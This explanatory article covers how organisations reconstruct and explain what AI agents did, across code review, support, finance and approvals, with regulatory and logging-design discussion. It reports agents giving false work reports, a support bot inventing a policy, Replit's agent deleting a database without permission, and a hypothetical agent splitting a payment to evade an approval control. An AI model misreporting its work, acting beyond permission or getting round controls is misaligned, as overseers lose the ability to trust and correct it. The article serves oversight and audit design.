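# Explaining what an AI agent did after it acted

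## What an agent leaves behind when it acts

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on their results over many steps. Organisations now let agents change code, sort support requests, move money and pass items for approval. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 proposed code changes that five coding agents submitted within six months. Sooner or later someone asks what an agent did, whether it had permission, and why it did that instead of something else. How well anyone can answer depends on which records the agent's work produced and who or what wrote them.

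### One run, step by step

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should not have.

The language model in this story only takes in text and produces text, so it never interacts directly with the mail server. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and can record both. A tool call is a request by the model to read, write, run or send something, or to make a payment.

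A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from instruction to final message. In this example, the run starts when the harness sends the model the employee's instruction, a standing set of instructions (the system prompt) and a list of available tools. The model writes a line or two about what to do next and requests a lookup in the customer database. The harness performs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back. The model then requests the outside query and later the email, and the harness carries out each request and returns the result. The run ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call. Ben Sghaier and colleagues show the same loop for a coding agent repairing a failing test, where every call to the model includes the full history of reasoning, tool calls and outputs.

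Some writers say "scaffold" for part or all of the harness. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the older word covered what engineers assemble before the model starts, but harnesses now rebuild much of that material during the run, so the distinction rarely holds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms and notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. If the email disclosed too much, the fault may lie in either the harness or the model.

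### What remains afterwards

| Record | Who or what writes it | In the email run |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The model, before acting | "Look up the account, then write to the customer" |
| Visible reasoning | The model, while working; the provider controls how much of it anyone sees | Text about which account details the email needs |
| Action log | The harness | The lookup, the query and the send, with their inputs and results |
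| Work report | The model, at the end | "I have emailed the customer about the renewal" |
| Changed state of outside systems | The outside systems | A message in the recipient's inbox, an entry on the mail server |

A session transcript contains the instructions and everything in this table except the outside state. It mixes text from the model with text from the harness, and the two look alike on screen. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model does the reasoning, while the harness executes tool calls, keeps the memory and does the logging. A line from the harness recording that the mail server accepted a message is therefore evidence about the mail server, whereas a line from the model saying that it checked the draft for personal data is evidence only that the model wrote that line.

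Visible reasoning is the text a model writes while working out what to do, if the provider shows it. Providers often do not. Anthropic says in its documentation that API customers never see the raw text, only a summary, and that many of its models omit even the summary by default. An Anthropic support page says customers receive the reasoning as encrypted blocks, which they send back with each exchange so that the model keeps its context. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company's hosted models will not offer the raw text "for the time being", unlike the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. A company can therefore have a complete record of a run but be unable to read the model's reasoning in it.

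The work report is the message in which an agent tells its user what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that this report often becomes the main account of what happened, because developers rarely follow each action and agents that resume a task later depend on notes about the earlier work. In one of their cases, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after being challenged. The routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the edit, but its claim about what the edit did was false. The researchers found this kind of mismatch in 37% of the 435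 reports they sampled.

The remaining item in the table is the outside world, the only one that nobody wrote as an account of anything. In an example from Anthropic's guide to evaluations, an agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The state of the outside world can settle a dispute about results, but it holds little information about how they came about.

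### The questions people ask

The morning after the complaint, someone at the company wants to know what happened. They should be able to find out from the action log if it contains the recipient and full text of the message, not just a record that the agent sent one.

Context is harder to capture. Nian and colleagues extend their example to suppose that a policy check had blocked the agent's first email, the agent had tried again with different wording, and a human had approved the second version. An investigator with a log of only the lookup and the final send couldn't tell whether the agent had run without incident or worked around a rule.

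Determining whether the email was permitted requires a rule as well as a record of what happened. If the rule requires approval before the agent uses the email tool, a log that doesn't record approvals can't show whether the agent followed it. Responsibility usually runs along a chain from the employee to the agent to the tool to the outside service, perhaps with an approver in between, and the log may show only the last link.

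Nian and colleagues also ask whether the evidence is trustworthy, and they derive five conditions for a sound audit from these questions. They do not ask why the agent chose to write what it wrote. In their view, an audit concerns actions that fall under some policy, "not every latent model state".

Others also want to know why the agent acted. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) holds that an operator must be able to establish afterwards why an agent took an action and which input caused it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, asks how agents can log "their actions and intent" in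 a tamper-proof and verifiable way.

An agent's actions are easier to verify than its intent. Tool calls, approvals, rules and user accounts all exist outside the model, so software can record them as they occur, and a second system can often confirm them. For example, a mail server has its own entry for an email the agent sent. The agent's choice took place inside the model's computation, and the only readable account of it is more text from the same model. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) call such reasoning traces self-reported and warn that they can diverge from what actually drove the behaviour. A tamper-evident log, which lets people detect later changes, can prove that nobody edited the model's statement of intent, but it can't prove that the statement was true when the model wrote it.

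"The agent included the account number because the template had a field for it" implies that the agent would have left the number out if the field hadn't been there. Even a complete log covers only the run that happened, so someone has to test this by replay, which means running the agent again from a saved point with recorded or altered inputs. A successful replay identifies an input that made a difference, but most people mean more than that by a reason.

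In looser, everyday use, people also ask "why" to find out what made an action acceptable. A manager can answer that by pointing to a policy, without knowing anything about the model's computation. Much of the disagreement about explanations is about which of these senses the person asking means.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing means reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Reconstruction here means working out from surviving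 evidence what happened in a run, in what order and under whose authority.

All of this requires more than observability, the engineers' term for the dashboards and traces they use to watch a system work. A dashboard can show that the agent sent an email without showing the approval or the account behind the request, and its records may not be protected against later edits.

The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Given its definitions, this is nearly true by construction. In ordinary speech, though, accountability belongs to a person who has to answer for something, and a company can name such a person for an agent even if nobody could reconstruct its runs. There is a real dispute over whether that arrangement is worth anything, and the definitions alone do not settle it.

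### How this differs from explaining a prediction

Research on explainable AI developed around models that turn one input into one output, $y = f(x)$, rather than around agents. For example, a model might take a job advertisement and label it "IT" or "not IT", and the explanation identifies which parts of the advertisement mattered. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, give each word or feature a score for its influence on the output.

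Chaduvula and colleagues treat an agent's run as a sequence of steps. At each step $t$, the agent is in some internal state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and gets back an observation $o_t$, which feeds into the state at the next step. Success or failure is a property of the whole sequence. People want to know why the agent picked a particular tool at a particular moment, or why it never recovered from an early error, and they can't learn that from a list of influential words.

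The team also tried to show the difference by experiment. On job advertisements, the ranking of influential features stayed fairly stable when they perturbed the input (a rank correlation of 0.86 for a simple classifier and 0.61 for a small neural network). For agents, they took 50 airline customer-service tasks and had a language model read each trace and mark which of six behavioural rules the agent had broken. It marked the agent as losing track of the task's state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The team then applied SHAP to those marks, which ranked the violations that tend to accompany failure across all runs but did not diagnose any single run.

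The experiment is weak evidence, and the argument from the structure of the problem is better. The paper's percentages imply 31 successful runs, but its summary gives 28. SHAP also received only one set of yes-or-no marks per run, and no method could have identified the step that went wrong from those marks.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers analyse a model's internal computation to find the components that produce a behaviour. Chaduvula and colleagues note that this work remains focused on a single inference step, one pass in which the model turns an input into an output. The email run has several such steps, with a database, an outside service and perhaps a human approver in between. Interpretability might one day help explain why the model wrote a particular sentence, but it can't show who approved the email.

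### Why ordinary software is easier

Banks and hospitals have kept audit trails of their computer systems for decades. When a conventional program does something strange, a programmer can read the source code, find the rule that applied, and usually reproduce the fault by feeding in the same data.

*AI Identity* (2026) notes that an agent given the same prompt can take materially different actions on successive runs. According to Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. An investigator who repeats the email task and gets a harmless email has therefore learned very little about yesterday's email.

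Runs are also long, and each result feeds into everything after it, so a record the agent misreads early on can affect an action much later. Researchers who study failures look for the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have changed a failed outcome. A full list of events does not show which step that was. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that even when tools make every event visible, reviewers still have to work out which actions and checks matter for a particular conclusion.

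The agent itself keeps changing. The five open-source harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for two conventional developer tools, and in one session the harness updated itself without the user doing anything. An update can alter which tools the model has or what it sees of earlier steps. The team held the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 programming tasks. Later versions did not solve a significantly larger share of the tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tool calls and nearly twice as much text. A record that names the model but not the harness version therefore omits a good part of the agent that acted.

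Even the request that starts a run can be vague. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, describes a click on a "Pay" button as a clear grant of intent. But an agent may get a scanned invoice and a spoken command, and have to infer from them how far its authority extends.

South warns that agents often act indistinguishably from the users they serve. If the email agent logs in with the employee's credentials, the mail server's entry looks just like one for an email the employee typed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 43% of organisations surveyed let agents use shared service accounts, 31% let them run under human identities, and 68% could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. The survey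 had 228 respondents, and Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. South proposes delegation, in which the agent proves that it acts on someone's behalf and remains identifiable as an agent.

### Three views of a good explanation

People who agree on these difficulties still disagree about what an explanation should be based on. Some hold that a complete action log, which the harness writes and nobody can alter undetected, is the explanation, and that anything the model adds is commentary. Others think the agent should give its own account, because a list of actions does not contain the reasons for them. A third group accepts a short record of the decision, its grounds, the rule behind it and who made it, as long as a responsible person answers for it.

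## Who asks for an explanation in code review, support, finance and approvals

Which of these views seems right depends a lot on who is asking. A programmer who has to accept or reject a change within hours has different needs from an auditor who reviews the same company's accounts nine months later.

In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes process-based from outcome-based explanations. A process-based explanation shows that an organisation followed good practice in designing and running its AI system. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasons for a single decision in everyday language. A company that tested its support agent carefully and trained its staff may still be unable to explain to a customer why the agent refused a refund. Or it may be able to explain that refusal without knowing whether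 the agent treats similar customers alike.

The ICO lists six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. When someone disputes a single run, the most important are rationale (why the agent did it), data (what information it used) and responsibility (whom to ask for a human review). The ICO concedes that a responsibility explanation is strictly a matter of process, and it lets an organisation name a team instead of a person. Much of the guidance on rationale is about variables and parameters whose influence an engineer can measure, which suits a credit-scoring model better than an agent.

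### Code review

A coding agent takes a bug report, edits files, runs tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description. A reviewer decides whether the change should go into the product. The reviewer asks questions within hours or days, while the person who started the agent is still available to answer them.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written largely by AI. Of the 195 who gave a substantive answer about how communication differed for these pull requests, 60% described asking for concrete validation, such as tests or logs, 38% described having to reconstruct missing intent or project context, and 29% wanted a human to own the change. One respondent said that a human author's thought process and trade-offs are easy to infer.

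Survey respondents also said how willing they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automated tests. The gap between human and AI changes was widest for refactoring, where the author reorganises code and claims that its behaviour stays the same. 52% were likely to accept a human's refactoring, but only 20% were likely to accept an AI's. That makes sense, because tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, and for the rest a reviewer relies on the author having understood why the old code looked the way it did. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller, because the question about the human's change always came first and the AI question referred to additional human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper bounds.

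Agents write descriptions, often long ones, but 65% of respondents said they had put off a review because an AI-generated description was vague or generic, the most common reason given. A specific description can also be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' study, an agent reported creating database tables when its routine had discarded every command.

An engineer who traces a fault months later is in a worse position than the reviewer. Version control, the software that stores every change to the code, shows which lines changed, when, and under whose account. It does not normally store the instruction that started the agent's run or the approaches the agent tried and dropped. Suppose the engineer finds a change that raised the retry limit from three to seven. The changed line doesn't show whether a customer needed the higher limit, in which case the engineer should leave it alone, or the agent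 raised it to get an unreliable test to pass, in which case it may be the cause of the fault.

An engineer can ask a human colleague to explain a code change. A new session with the same model will also give an explanation, but it will be guessing from the code unless someone supplies the record of the original session. For this reason, some teams tag agent-written changes or save the session alongside them.

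Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when generated code arrives without a rationale, validation or an owner. Projects have started to shift that work back to contributors. Their paper cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. About half of those policies required contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% required human involvement.

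### Support triage

AI support agents read incoming messages, label them by topic and urgency, assign them to a queue and often write the reply. Some can also issue refunds. The customer usually asks for the explanation, often on the same day. For example, a customer might ask why a report of a total outage waited nine hours behind questions about invoices.

The ticketing system may record that the triage agent set the priority to "low" at 09:14, but not the customer's message or the instructions the agent was following. The customer may have added details at 09:20, and the company may have rewritten the instructions since. Without the 09:14 versions of both, nobody can tell whether the agent misread a clear report or correctly applied a rule that ranks customers by the size of their contract. The company should fix the agent in the first case and the rule in the second.

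A person can reread a single misrouted ticket and move it in two minutes, so an explanation is often not worth the trouble. Support managers have more use for explanations, because they see complaints accumulate and want to know whether the errors have something in common. If an agent tended to rank messages in clumsy English lower, it could do so on thousands of tickets while each decision looked defensible. A manager would notice only by comparing many runs, so the system has to store the same facts about each one.

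Disputes about a stated policy are worse because the customer may already have acted on it. In April 2025, users of the code editor Cursor found that logging in on one machine ended their session on another. One of them wrote to support, and an AI system signing as "Sam" replied that the logouts were due to a policy of one device per subscription. The company had no such policy. Michael Truell, a co-founder, publicly acknowledged the error after users had begun announcing cancellations.

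The ticket in a case like that accurately records a false statement. To find the cause, the company needs to know which documents the agent retrieved before it answered. If the agent repeated an outdated help page, whoever maintains the help pages needs to update it. If the agent retrieved the right page and contradicted it, or retrieved nothing and made up a plausible policy, correcting the help pages won't fix the problem. Customers mainly want to know whether the policy exists and whether the company will honour what its agent told them.

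In most support disputes, the company has no specific legal duty to give reasons. A contract may entitle a customer to a refund without entitling them to an explanation of how the agent decided to refuse it. That changes when an agent makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as closing an account they rely on for income.

### Finance

Finance departments can use agents to match invoices with orders, draft accounting entries and prepare payments. Auditors arrive months later, and they mostly test controls rather than ask why an agent did something. Controls are the checks that should stop errors and fraud, such as a second approval for payments above a certain sum. An auditor picks a sample of payments and looks for evidence that someone with the authority to check each one did so before the money left.

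An accounting system stores the amount, the date, the accounts affected and the user who posted the entry. Suppose payments above £10,000 need a second approval. An agent requests a payment of £14,000, the system blocks it, and the agent then makes two payments of £7,000. The ledger contains two valid payments. The blocked request, which reveals that the agent split the payment to avoid the second approval, may appear only in the harness's record.

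Shared accounts cause a similar problem. Companies try not to let the same person add a supplier and pay it. If an agent and a clerk share a service account, as many organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey allowed, the ledger cannot show that the two jobs stayed separate.

The public and industry bodies that supervise financial firms look at the same records and have begun to comment on agents. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human validation or beyond the authority their user intended, and that multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. It also suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. The report offers points to consider and creates no new duties, so firms can't tell from it how much explanation will satisfy an examiner.

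Industry guidance is more specific. FINOS, a foundation through which banks and technology companies develop shared open-source software, describes four levels of record-keeping in FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*:

| Tier | What the firm keeps | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic security logs and a written justification for keeping so little | Low-stakes work under human oversight, including software development with code review |
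| 1 | Prompts, data sources, tool calls and final decisions | Moderate stakes |
| 2 | The same, plus reasoning that the agent writes before each tool call | Customer-facing decisions and regulated activities that require an explanation |
| 3 | The same, plus full context and tamper-evident storage | High-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems |

The framework's Tier 1 lets a firm reconstruct "what happened" but not "why it happened". Disagreement about explanations starts at Tier 2, because everything it adds is text from the model. Logging the reasoning before the tool call stops the agent from fitting its story to the result, but the text may still not describe what produced the call. FINOS also warns that some providers hide their models' reasoning, and that a firm using such a model cannot fully reach Tier 3 however much it spends.

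The Tier 0 advice to keep few records looks doubtful for code. It reduces the risk of leaking data, and a reviewer who is unsure about a change can ask its contributor the same day. But this doesn't help an engineer who finds a fault a year later, unless the reviewer wrote down the reasons for the change.

### Reasons owed to a refused applicant

The law on giving reasons is most detailed in lending. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell applicants about an adverse action, such as a refusal of credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets the detailed rules in Regulation B. Under its *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A notice of refusal must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to them. If it only mentions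 the right, the applicant has 60 days to ask for the reasons and the lender has 30 days to answer. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards is not specific enough.

Under the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" or "age of automobile" as a reason, even if the connection between the car's age and repaying a loan is unclear. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

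With a conventional credit score, a lender can calculate the principal reasons for a refusal. The commentary suggests, for example, choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. An agent that reads bank statements and a covering letter and then recommends a refusal has no list of scored factors to compare. The lender can ask the model for its four principal reasons and print them, but then the accuracy of a legal notice depends on whether the model correctly reports why it recommended the refusal.

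Lenders can avoid the problem by having the agent gather documents and using a conventional score to make the decision. Where a lender combines a score with a judgement of the applicant's record, the commentary requires the reasons to come from whichever component the applicant failed. If that component is the score, the lender can calculate the reasons as before, provided the agent collected the right data.

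US lenders must still explain adverse credit decisions under Regulation B, but they have less federal guidance on how to do so. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a 2022 circular on adverse-action notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) reports that a 2023 circular on the sample forms for these notices was also withdrawn. The CFPB did not question the documents' content in its withdrawal notice, according to NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It has also amended Regulation B with effect from July 2026, but the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*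 concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not notices.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions, about credit or anything else, that have legal or similarly significant effects. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when accepting or refusing a contract. By the same logic, an agent's output may fall under Article 22 even when it is called a recommendation, if the people who receive it nearly always follow it.

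In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must do. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), no more than the sums in many support disputes. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

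According to the case summary in Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it applied but need not disclose the algorithm. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, closed proceedings can deal with them. The case concerned an automated score, not an agent. A scoring procedure is the same for every applicant, but an agent may consult different records for two similar applications. To describe the procedure behind one refusal, a company would need to know what the agent looked up in that run.

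The UK has since moved away from the EU's approach. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, which have applied since 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They let organisations automate significant decisions more freely, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations that do so must give the people affected information about the decisions and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

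The ICO's March 2026 draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, interprets "information about decisions" as an explanation of the outcome, and repeating the privacy notice is not enough. For an automated decision about a loan, a person might need to know what data the system processed, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. If someone contests the decision, the organisation should respond within one month, but it can take two more months if the request is complex.

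The draft's recommendations on audit trails are harder to meet. It advises organisations to use a system that can show the key decision points and the factors considered at each one. If the system considered alternatives, the organisation should understand why it did not prefer them. A harness can log the factors an agent looked up, but the only record of why the agent did not choose an alternative is the model's own text.

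Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using AI. It covers decisions that organisations base on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The person affected can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right is not limited to fully automated decisions, so a bank whose loan officer signs off on an agent's assessment could also owe this explanation.

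It is unclear when people can use the Article 86 right. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU had postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For Annex III systems, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amending text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. So the right formally applies already, but it refers to the high-risk category, whose classification rules do not yet apply.

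Article 111, also amended, supports the later date. When the classification rules start to apply, the Act will cover operators of high-risk systems already in use only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way. On that reading, a bank could run today's credit system for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. A customer who wants reasons now would do better to rely on the GDPR.

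### Approvals

Many organisations manage the risks of agents by having a person approve certain actions. The agent prepares a payment, a deletion or a grant of access, and the harness waits until someone clicks "approve". If the action turns out badly, a security investigator or the approver's manager wants to know within hours who let it through. An auditor may ask the same question a year later. The approver also has a stake in the answer because they are likely to be blamed.

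A typical record of an approval gives a name, a time and the word "approved". Suppose an agent asks for approval to pay invoice 4471, for £18,200, and its tool call contains a new bank account number for the supplier, taken from a fraudulent email. Either the approver overlooked the new number on the screen, or the screen didn't show it and whoever designed the screen is at fault. The record doesn't show which happened. It also doesn't show whether the harness carried out exactly what the person approved, since the agent may have revised the request after the approval. At a minimum, someone must be able to recover what the approver saw.

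Agents sometimes act without the approval they were told to get. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the production database, even though he had told it to make no further changes without permission. His instruction was text in the conversation, and the agent was technically able to act without approval. An investigator who finds such an instruction in a transcript knows what someone asked for, but still has to check whether anything outside the model enforced it.

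Approvals also affect which legal duties apply. Under the UK's new Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. An organisation that relies on staff approvals to stay outside the rules on automated decisions may one day have to show that its staff were meaningfully involved. That will be difficult if the timestamps show that one employee approved 400 refusals in an hour.

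The ICO's draft is most specific about reviews after someone challenges a decision. The reviewer needs authority to change the outcome, suitable training and access to all the data the system used, and the organisation should record how they carried out the review. The ICO says human involvement during the decision must not be tokenistic either, so the same list is a reasonable test of an ordinary approval.

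US lending rules lead to a similar conclusion. Under the CFPB's commentary, when a person judges an application, the reasons given for refusing it must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed. If a loan officer refuses a loan on an agent's one-paragraph recommendation, without opening the file, the lender could hardly give the applicant reasons from the file as though the officer had weighed them. To write an accurate notice, the lender has to know what was on the officer's screen.

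### How the four settings compare

| Setting | Who asks | When | What they must learn | Cost of having no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Reviewer | Hours to days | What the change is for and who stands behind it | Delay, or a change that nobody understands |
| Code review | Engineer tracing a fault | Months or years | Whether an odd line was deliberate | Slow repairs, and fear of touching the code |
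| Support triage | Customer | Usually the same day | Whether the result or the stated policy is right | A lost customer, or a promise the company must honour |
| Support triage | Support manager | Weeks | Whether errors share a cause | The same error many times over |
| Finance | Auditor or supervisor | Months | Whether each control operated | A failed audit test or a regulatory finding |
| Finance | Refused applicant | 30 days for a US notice; one month for a UK challenge | Which factors counted, and how to contest them | A breach of the law, and a refusal the applicant cannot challenge |
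| Approvals | Investigator, manager or auditor | Hours to a year | Who approved what, and what they saw | Blame on the wrong person, and an approval that proves nothing |

Auditors and people investigating approvals can get most of what they need from software that records events outside the model. Reviewers and engineers want to know the purpose of an action, which the person who assigned the task may be able to explain instead of the agent. Explaining a refusal to an applicant is hardest, because a truthful answer depends on which factors influenced a decision the model may have made internally.

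A missing explanation also harms different people in each case. When a code change arrives without a rationale, the company's own engineers lose time, so the company has a reason to improve its records without being forced to. When a lender refuses an application without explanation, the harm falls on the applicant, who has no access to the lender's records. This is presumably one reason legislators have set deadlines for lenders but left code review to the people who do it.

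## The view that a complete action log is the explanation

Suppose a support agent refunds £340 for a faulty coffee machine, and a month later an auditor asks whether it was allowed to. The agent's work report says that a supervisor approved the refund. People who take the log view give that statement almost no weight, because the agent is under investigation and Yang and colleagues found mismatches in more than a third of the coding agents' reports they sampled. On the log view, the auditor should instead have records that software outside the model made during the refund, and an explanation can only be as good as those records.

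The best argument for this view is that software can both observe an action and create protected evidence of it only during the run. Nian and colleagues compare this with what people can learn before and after. Before the run, engineers can inspect the agent's code and settings, but not its behaviour. Afterwards, investigators depend on whatever evidence survives. They can sometimes recover part of a missing log, but they can't recover an approval that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere. Signing the log a month later can't show that nobody changed it in the meantime.

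*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses the example of Replit's agent deleting Jason Lemkin's database. With a good log, an investigator can find out which command ran, which safety check evaluated it and whether a human approved it, without asking the agent.

Under Singapore's 2026 guidance, developers should build logging into the agent, and the companies that deploy it should protect the logs. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the agents' records consistent.

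### Where to capture the evidence

A company can record the refund at three places, and each of them misses something.

| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The model's input, the tool calls it requests, retries and results | Actions that reach a tool by another route |
| Tool gateway | Each call it allows or blocks, the rule it applied, any approval | The model's full input, and calls that avoid the gateway |
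| Receiving system | The payment that took effect and the account that requested it | Blocked attempts, and the instruction behind the request |

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a tool gateway, a separate service between the agent and its tools. The gateway pauses the agent whenever the model requests a tool call and extracts the text from the call's arguments, which are the details the model supplies, such as an amount or a database query. It scans this text for known signs of an attack, checks it against the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. The reviewer of a held call sees the tool's name and the full arguments before deciding.

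The timing of the gateway's record also matters. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging standard, requires software to record a refusal before the action would have run. A record written afterwards is not evidence that a check stopped the action. For high-risk systems, the draft calls for two records of any action that moves money, one of the authorisation and one of the result.

The draft lets an agent system keep its own log at the lowest levels of trust. At higher levels, it recommends that a separate component write the records and sign them with its own key. This precaution is sensible even though the harness normally writes the log, not the model, because a coding agent that can run any command on a developer's laptop may also be able to edit the harness's files, including its log. The agent can't easily edit records kept by a gateway on another machine.

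### What to record

Bindschaedler and colleagues divide each event into eight parts. In the refund run, they could look like this:

| Part of the record | In the refund run |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Refund £340 on order 5518 |
| Rule check | Refund rule, version 12: approval needed |
| Human approval | Osei, a supervisor, at 10:41, with the text Osei saw |
| Executed action | The exact request sent to the payment provider |
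| Effect | The provider's acceptance and reference number |
| Sources in context | The order record and the refund policy page |
| Software versions | The agent program, its tools and any add-ons |
| Delegation | Which agent passed on the task, and with what authority |

Recording the proposed action separately from the executed one helps locate faults. If the model proposed £340 and the payment provider received a request for £3,400, the error arose in the software between them. The text Osei saw would show whether an approver overlooked a detail or never had it on the screen.

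A useful log also records the versions of the model and its instructions. Sharif's draft requires the agent's software version but makes the model's name optional, and it suggests that the first record of a session identify the agent's configuration. Retries need their own records, as the example of the blocked email showed.

Named fields make these facts easier to find. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic logs and looked for the safety check that had evaluated a harmful command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. The team wrote both the incidents and the queries, so the difference would probably be smaller in practice.

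Proposals differ on how much of each action to log. Nian and colleagues want the full arguments and results, because a record that the agent called the refund tool is of little use without the amount. To protect personal data, Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and instead keeps a hash of them, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. An auditor who gets the original request from somewhere else can use the hash to confirm that it matches the logged one, but can't learn from the log alone that the refund was £340.

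Bindschaedler and colleagues offer a compromise in which the recorder encrypts the full content and stores it separately. An auditor investigating three events receives keys for only those three. This works as long as the separate store survives and the company cooperates.

### How records from several agents fit together

Engineers call the record of one operation a span and a set of linked spans a trace. Each span includes its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. The sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds an identifier for the whole workflow, the verified identity of the agent that made the request, the identity of the agent that received it, and the permissions sent with the request. If the support agent asks a second agent to check order 5518 for fraud, an investigator can start from the fraud check and follow the parent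 identifiers back to the customer's message.

These links show which step triggered which, but not necessarily whose authority the agent was using. Suppose Priya asks the support agent to settle complaints about coffee machines, and Tom asks it to clear a backlog of returns. Both let it issue refunds, and it works on both jobs at once through the same account. Order 5518 is part of both jobs. A log that records the refund but not the assignment behind it doesn't show whether the agent was acting for Priya or Tom.

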